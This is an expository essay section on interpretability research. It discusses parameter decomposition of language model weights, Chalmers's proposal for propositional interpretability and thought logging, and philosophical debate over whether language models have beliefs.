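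Early work applied these methods to toy models and to a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed the 24 weight matrices inside the layers of a small language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, but more than half of these are weights that convert tokens to and from activity, which Bushnaq and colleagues left out. Their method, called VPD, represents each weight matrix as a sum:

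W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to activity along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u. A ROME edit has the same form, so the method in effect describes the trained weights as a sum of many such edits. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows the parts to overlap.

A matrix can be split into a sum of parts in many ways. For example, the matrix that leaves the activity of two units unchanged is the sum of one part that copies unit 1 and another that copies unit 2. It is also the sum of two parts that copy the activity along any other pair of orthogonal directions. We cannot tell from the matrix alone which pair the network uses.

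VPD chooses among these possibilities by testing which parts the model needs. A separate network assigns every part an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. A part with importance 0 should be one that can be weakened or removed freely, while a part with importance 1 must stay at full strength. Training keeps the total importance low and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same no matter which unneeded parts are missing. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with random removals and with adversarial removals, which an optimization procedure selects to cause as much damage as possible.

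The unneeded parts must be removable individually as well as together without changing the output. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either alone shifts it by 3, so VPD should count both as important. The training therefore requires functional discreteness.

The final decomposition had about 10,000 working parts, of which the model needed an average of 205, or about 2 percent, per token. With all the parts present, its prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the parts with an importance above 0 raised the error to 2.94. This small increase represents a considerable loss of ability, since the original model had reached the same error after about 12 percent of its training.

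The decomposition was even weaker against adversarial removals. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions differed from the original model's, with 0 meaning no difference. The difference was 0.83 after a 20-step search for the most damaging combination of removals, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. Still, the supposedly unneeded parts can be separated only when interference is limited.

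VPD seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). In the activity-based methods they tested, larger dictionaries had more entries in use. The stable number is encouraging, but independent runs may still find different parts.

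The method is still unproven on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They linked each part to an entry in a sparse dictionary of the model's activity, so that the part is on only when its entry is active. To test whether the parts were interpretable, they gave a language model four texts that activated the same part and one that activated a different part. For parts from Gemma, the language model picked the odd one out 62 percent of the time with their method and 20 percent with VPD, which is no better than guessing.

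Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, so this comparison needs independent confirmation. Their method also lacks some of what made VPD relevant to functional discreteness. It omits VPD's training terms for making the parts match the original weights and for making unneeded parts removable in any combination, because adding them had mixed or negative effects. The method also relies on a sparse dictionary, so its parts may share the dictionary's instability between training runs.

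### Whether the parts form a hidden code

The parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found resemble the hidden code that critics of Ramsey, Stich and Garon proposed. These parts are hard to see in a list of weights and can share those weights, and the model can often work without the ones it does not need. In the second layer, one part responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

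Two other parts in that layer together direct attention to recent tokens across several attention heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of these parts, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect. Separately, they used their analysis to edit by hand the weights involved in predicting emotions.

However, these parts correspond to words and operations rather than propositions. They are closer to the shared operation of reversing a direction in Driscoll and colleagues' networks than to the belief that dogs have fur. Some also seem to serve two unrelated computations, one when the activity along their input direction is positive and the other when it is negative.

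A hidden code for beliefs would need a part, or a small group of parts, whose removal made the model lose one fact and keep the others. A rank-one part could in principle store a single fact by responding to "Eiffel Tower" and writing "Paris". But the model could instead combine a part for famous towers with a part for French things, and use both for many other facts. Researchers could test this by identifying the parts a model needs for a particular fact, removing them, and checking its answers about the same subject and similar ones. Until then, parameter decomposition provides some evidence for discrete operations in a language model's weights but little for discrete beliefs.

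### Stored and active attitudes

Chalmers divides propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, into dispositional ones, which last even when inactive, and occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. In a neural network, he places dispositional attitudes in the weights and occurrent ones in the activity, much as Egan suggested for connectionist models in 1995. Because ROME edits the weights, it changes something like a stored belief, whereas steering a feature changes only the current activity.

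He aims for what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough for this, because the concepts of killing and humans could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also have to know the attitude, since believing that an earthquake has happened is different from wanting one.

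Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system that would record an AI system's attitudes over time. In a chess game, the log might list the goal of winning and the judgment, with 80 percent confidence, that a certain move will win. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active or especially important attitudes. An extended log would also record which attitudes led to which others, so if it were accurate, it could show which of his two beliefs Clouseau used.

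Existing methods fall well short of this. With causal tracing, researchers must choose each fact in advance and examine it separately, and the method applies to beliefs but not to goals. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected features, but most of these seem to represent concepts rather than propositions.

In some experiments, researchers have read simple propositions from a network's activity. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes could read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Chalmers reports that when researchers changed the activity that represented a square, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

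Chalmers also describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who read out which person lives in which country. The task poses the same problem as Smolensky's strings, because the concepts Greg, Anna, Italy and France do not determine who lives where. Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names and another to find countries. A third probe matched them using a subspace in which a name and its matching country have the same values. The method works only for propositions of a prescribed form, but it suggests how a model can keep several propositions separate even when they share concepts.

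A system might also have no single correct thought log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, considers the view that a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organization. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might do this equally well, so the log would partly reflect the interpreter's choices. Feature dictionaries have a similar identifiability problem, but with features instead of beliefs. Chalmers allows interpreters to use all the facts about a system's weights and activity. These facts should rule out more interpretations than behaviour alone, but more than one may remain.

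### Whether language models have beliefs

Chalmers tries to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds by introducing generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. Other philosophers ask whether language models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe positions ranging from denial to full acceptance. Sceptics consider talk of a model's beliefs a category error that comes from treating machines like people. A milder view is that such talk is a useful fiction.

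Cappelen and Dever (2025) accept that language models have beliefs. They argue that we routinely and literally say that models answer questions, and are justified in doing so. On their view, answering a question presupposes a whole network of beliefs and intentions, so we are also justified in attributing those to models without first finding beliefs in the weights. If the argument succeeds, it supports the network of beliefs as a whole, but it does not establish that any one belief could be lost or become active separately.

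Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations, because the models' activity carries information about the world and affects what they write. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may have such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not consider the evidence decisive.

A model may change its answer when someone rewords the question, which is a serious obstacle to saying that it has beliefs. Chalmers replies that people also give many wrong answers and that models answer some questions consistently. He suggests that a model whose answers vary may be like a person who only partly believes something.

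Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), as summarized by Millière and Buckner, proposed four conditions for identifying belief-like states inside a model. The states must track the truth and be consistent with one another. The same method must be able to read them across different subjects, and the model must use them to produce its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein say current methods do not meet this standard. In a separate study, they found that probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the statements' negations. The probes had probably learned something that was only correlated with truth in the training examples.

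ROME edits provide evidence for the condition about use, because changing the association changes the model's answers in many contexts. They provide weaker evidence for consistency, because the edited model can say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but be unable to name it when asked for a tower in Rome. Consistency also limits how discrete a belief can be. If a model changed one answer but none of the answers that follow from it, it would pass the strictest version of the test for losing a single belief, but we would have reason to doubt that it had the belief at all.
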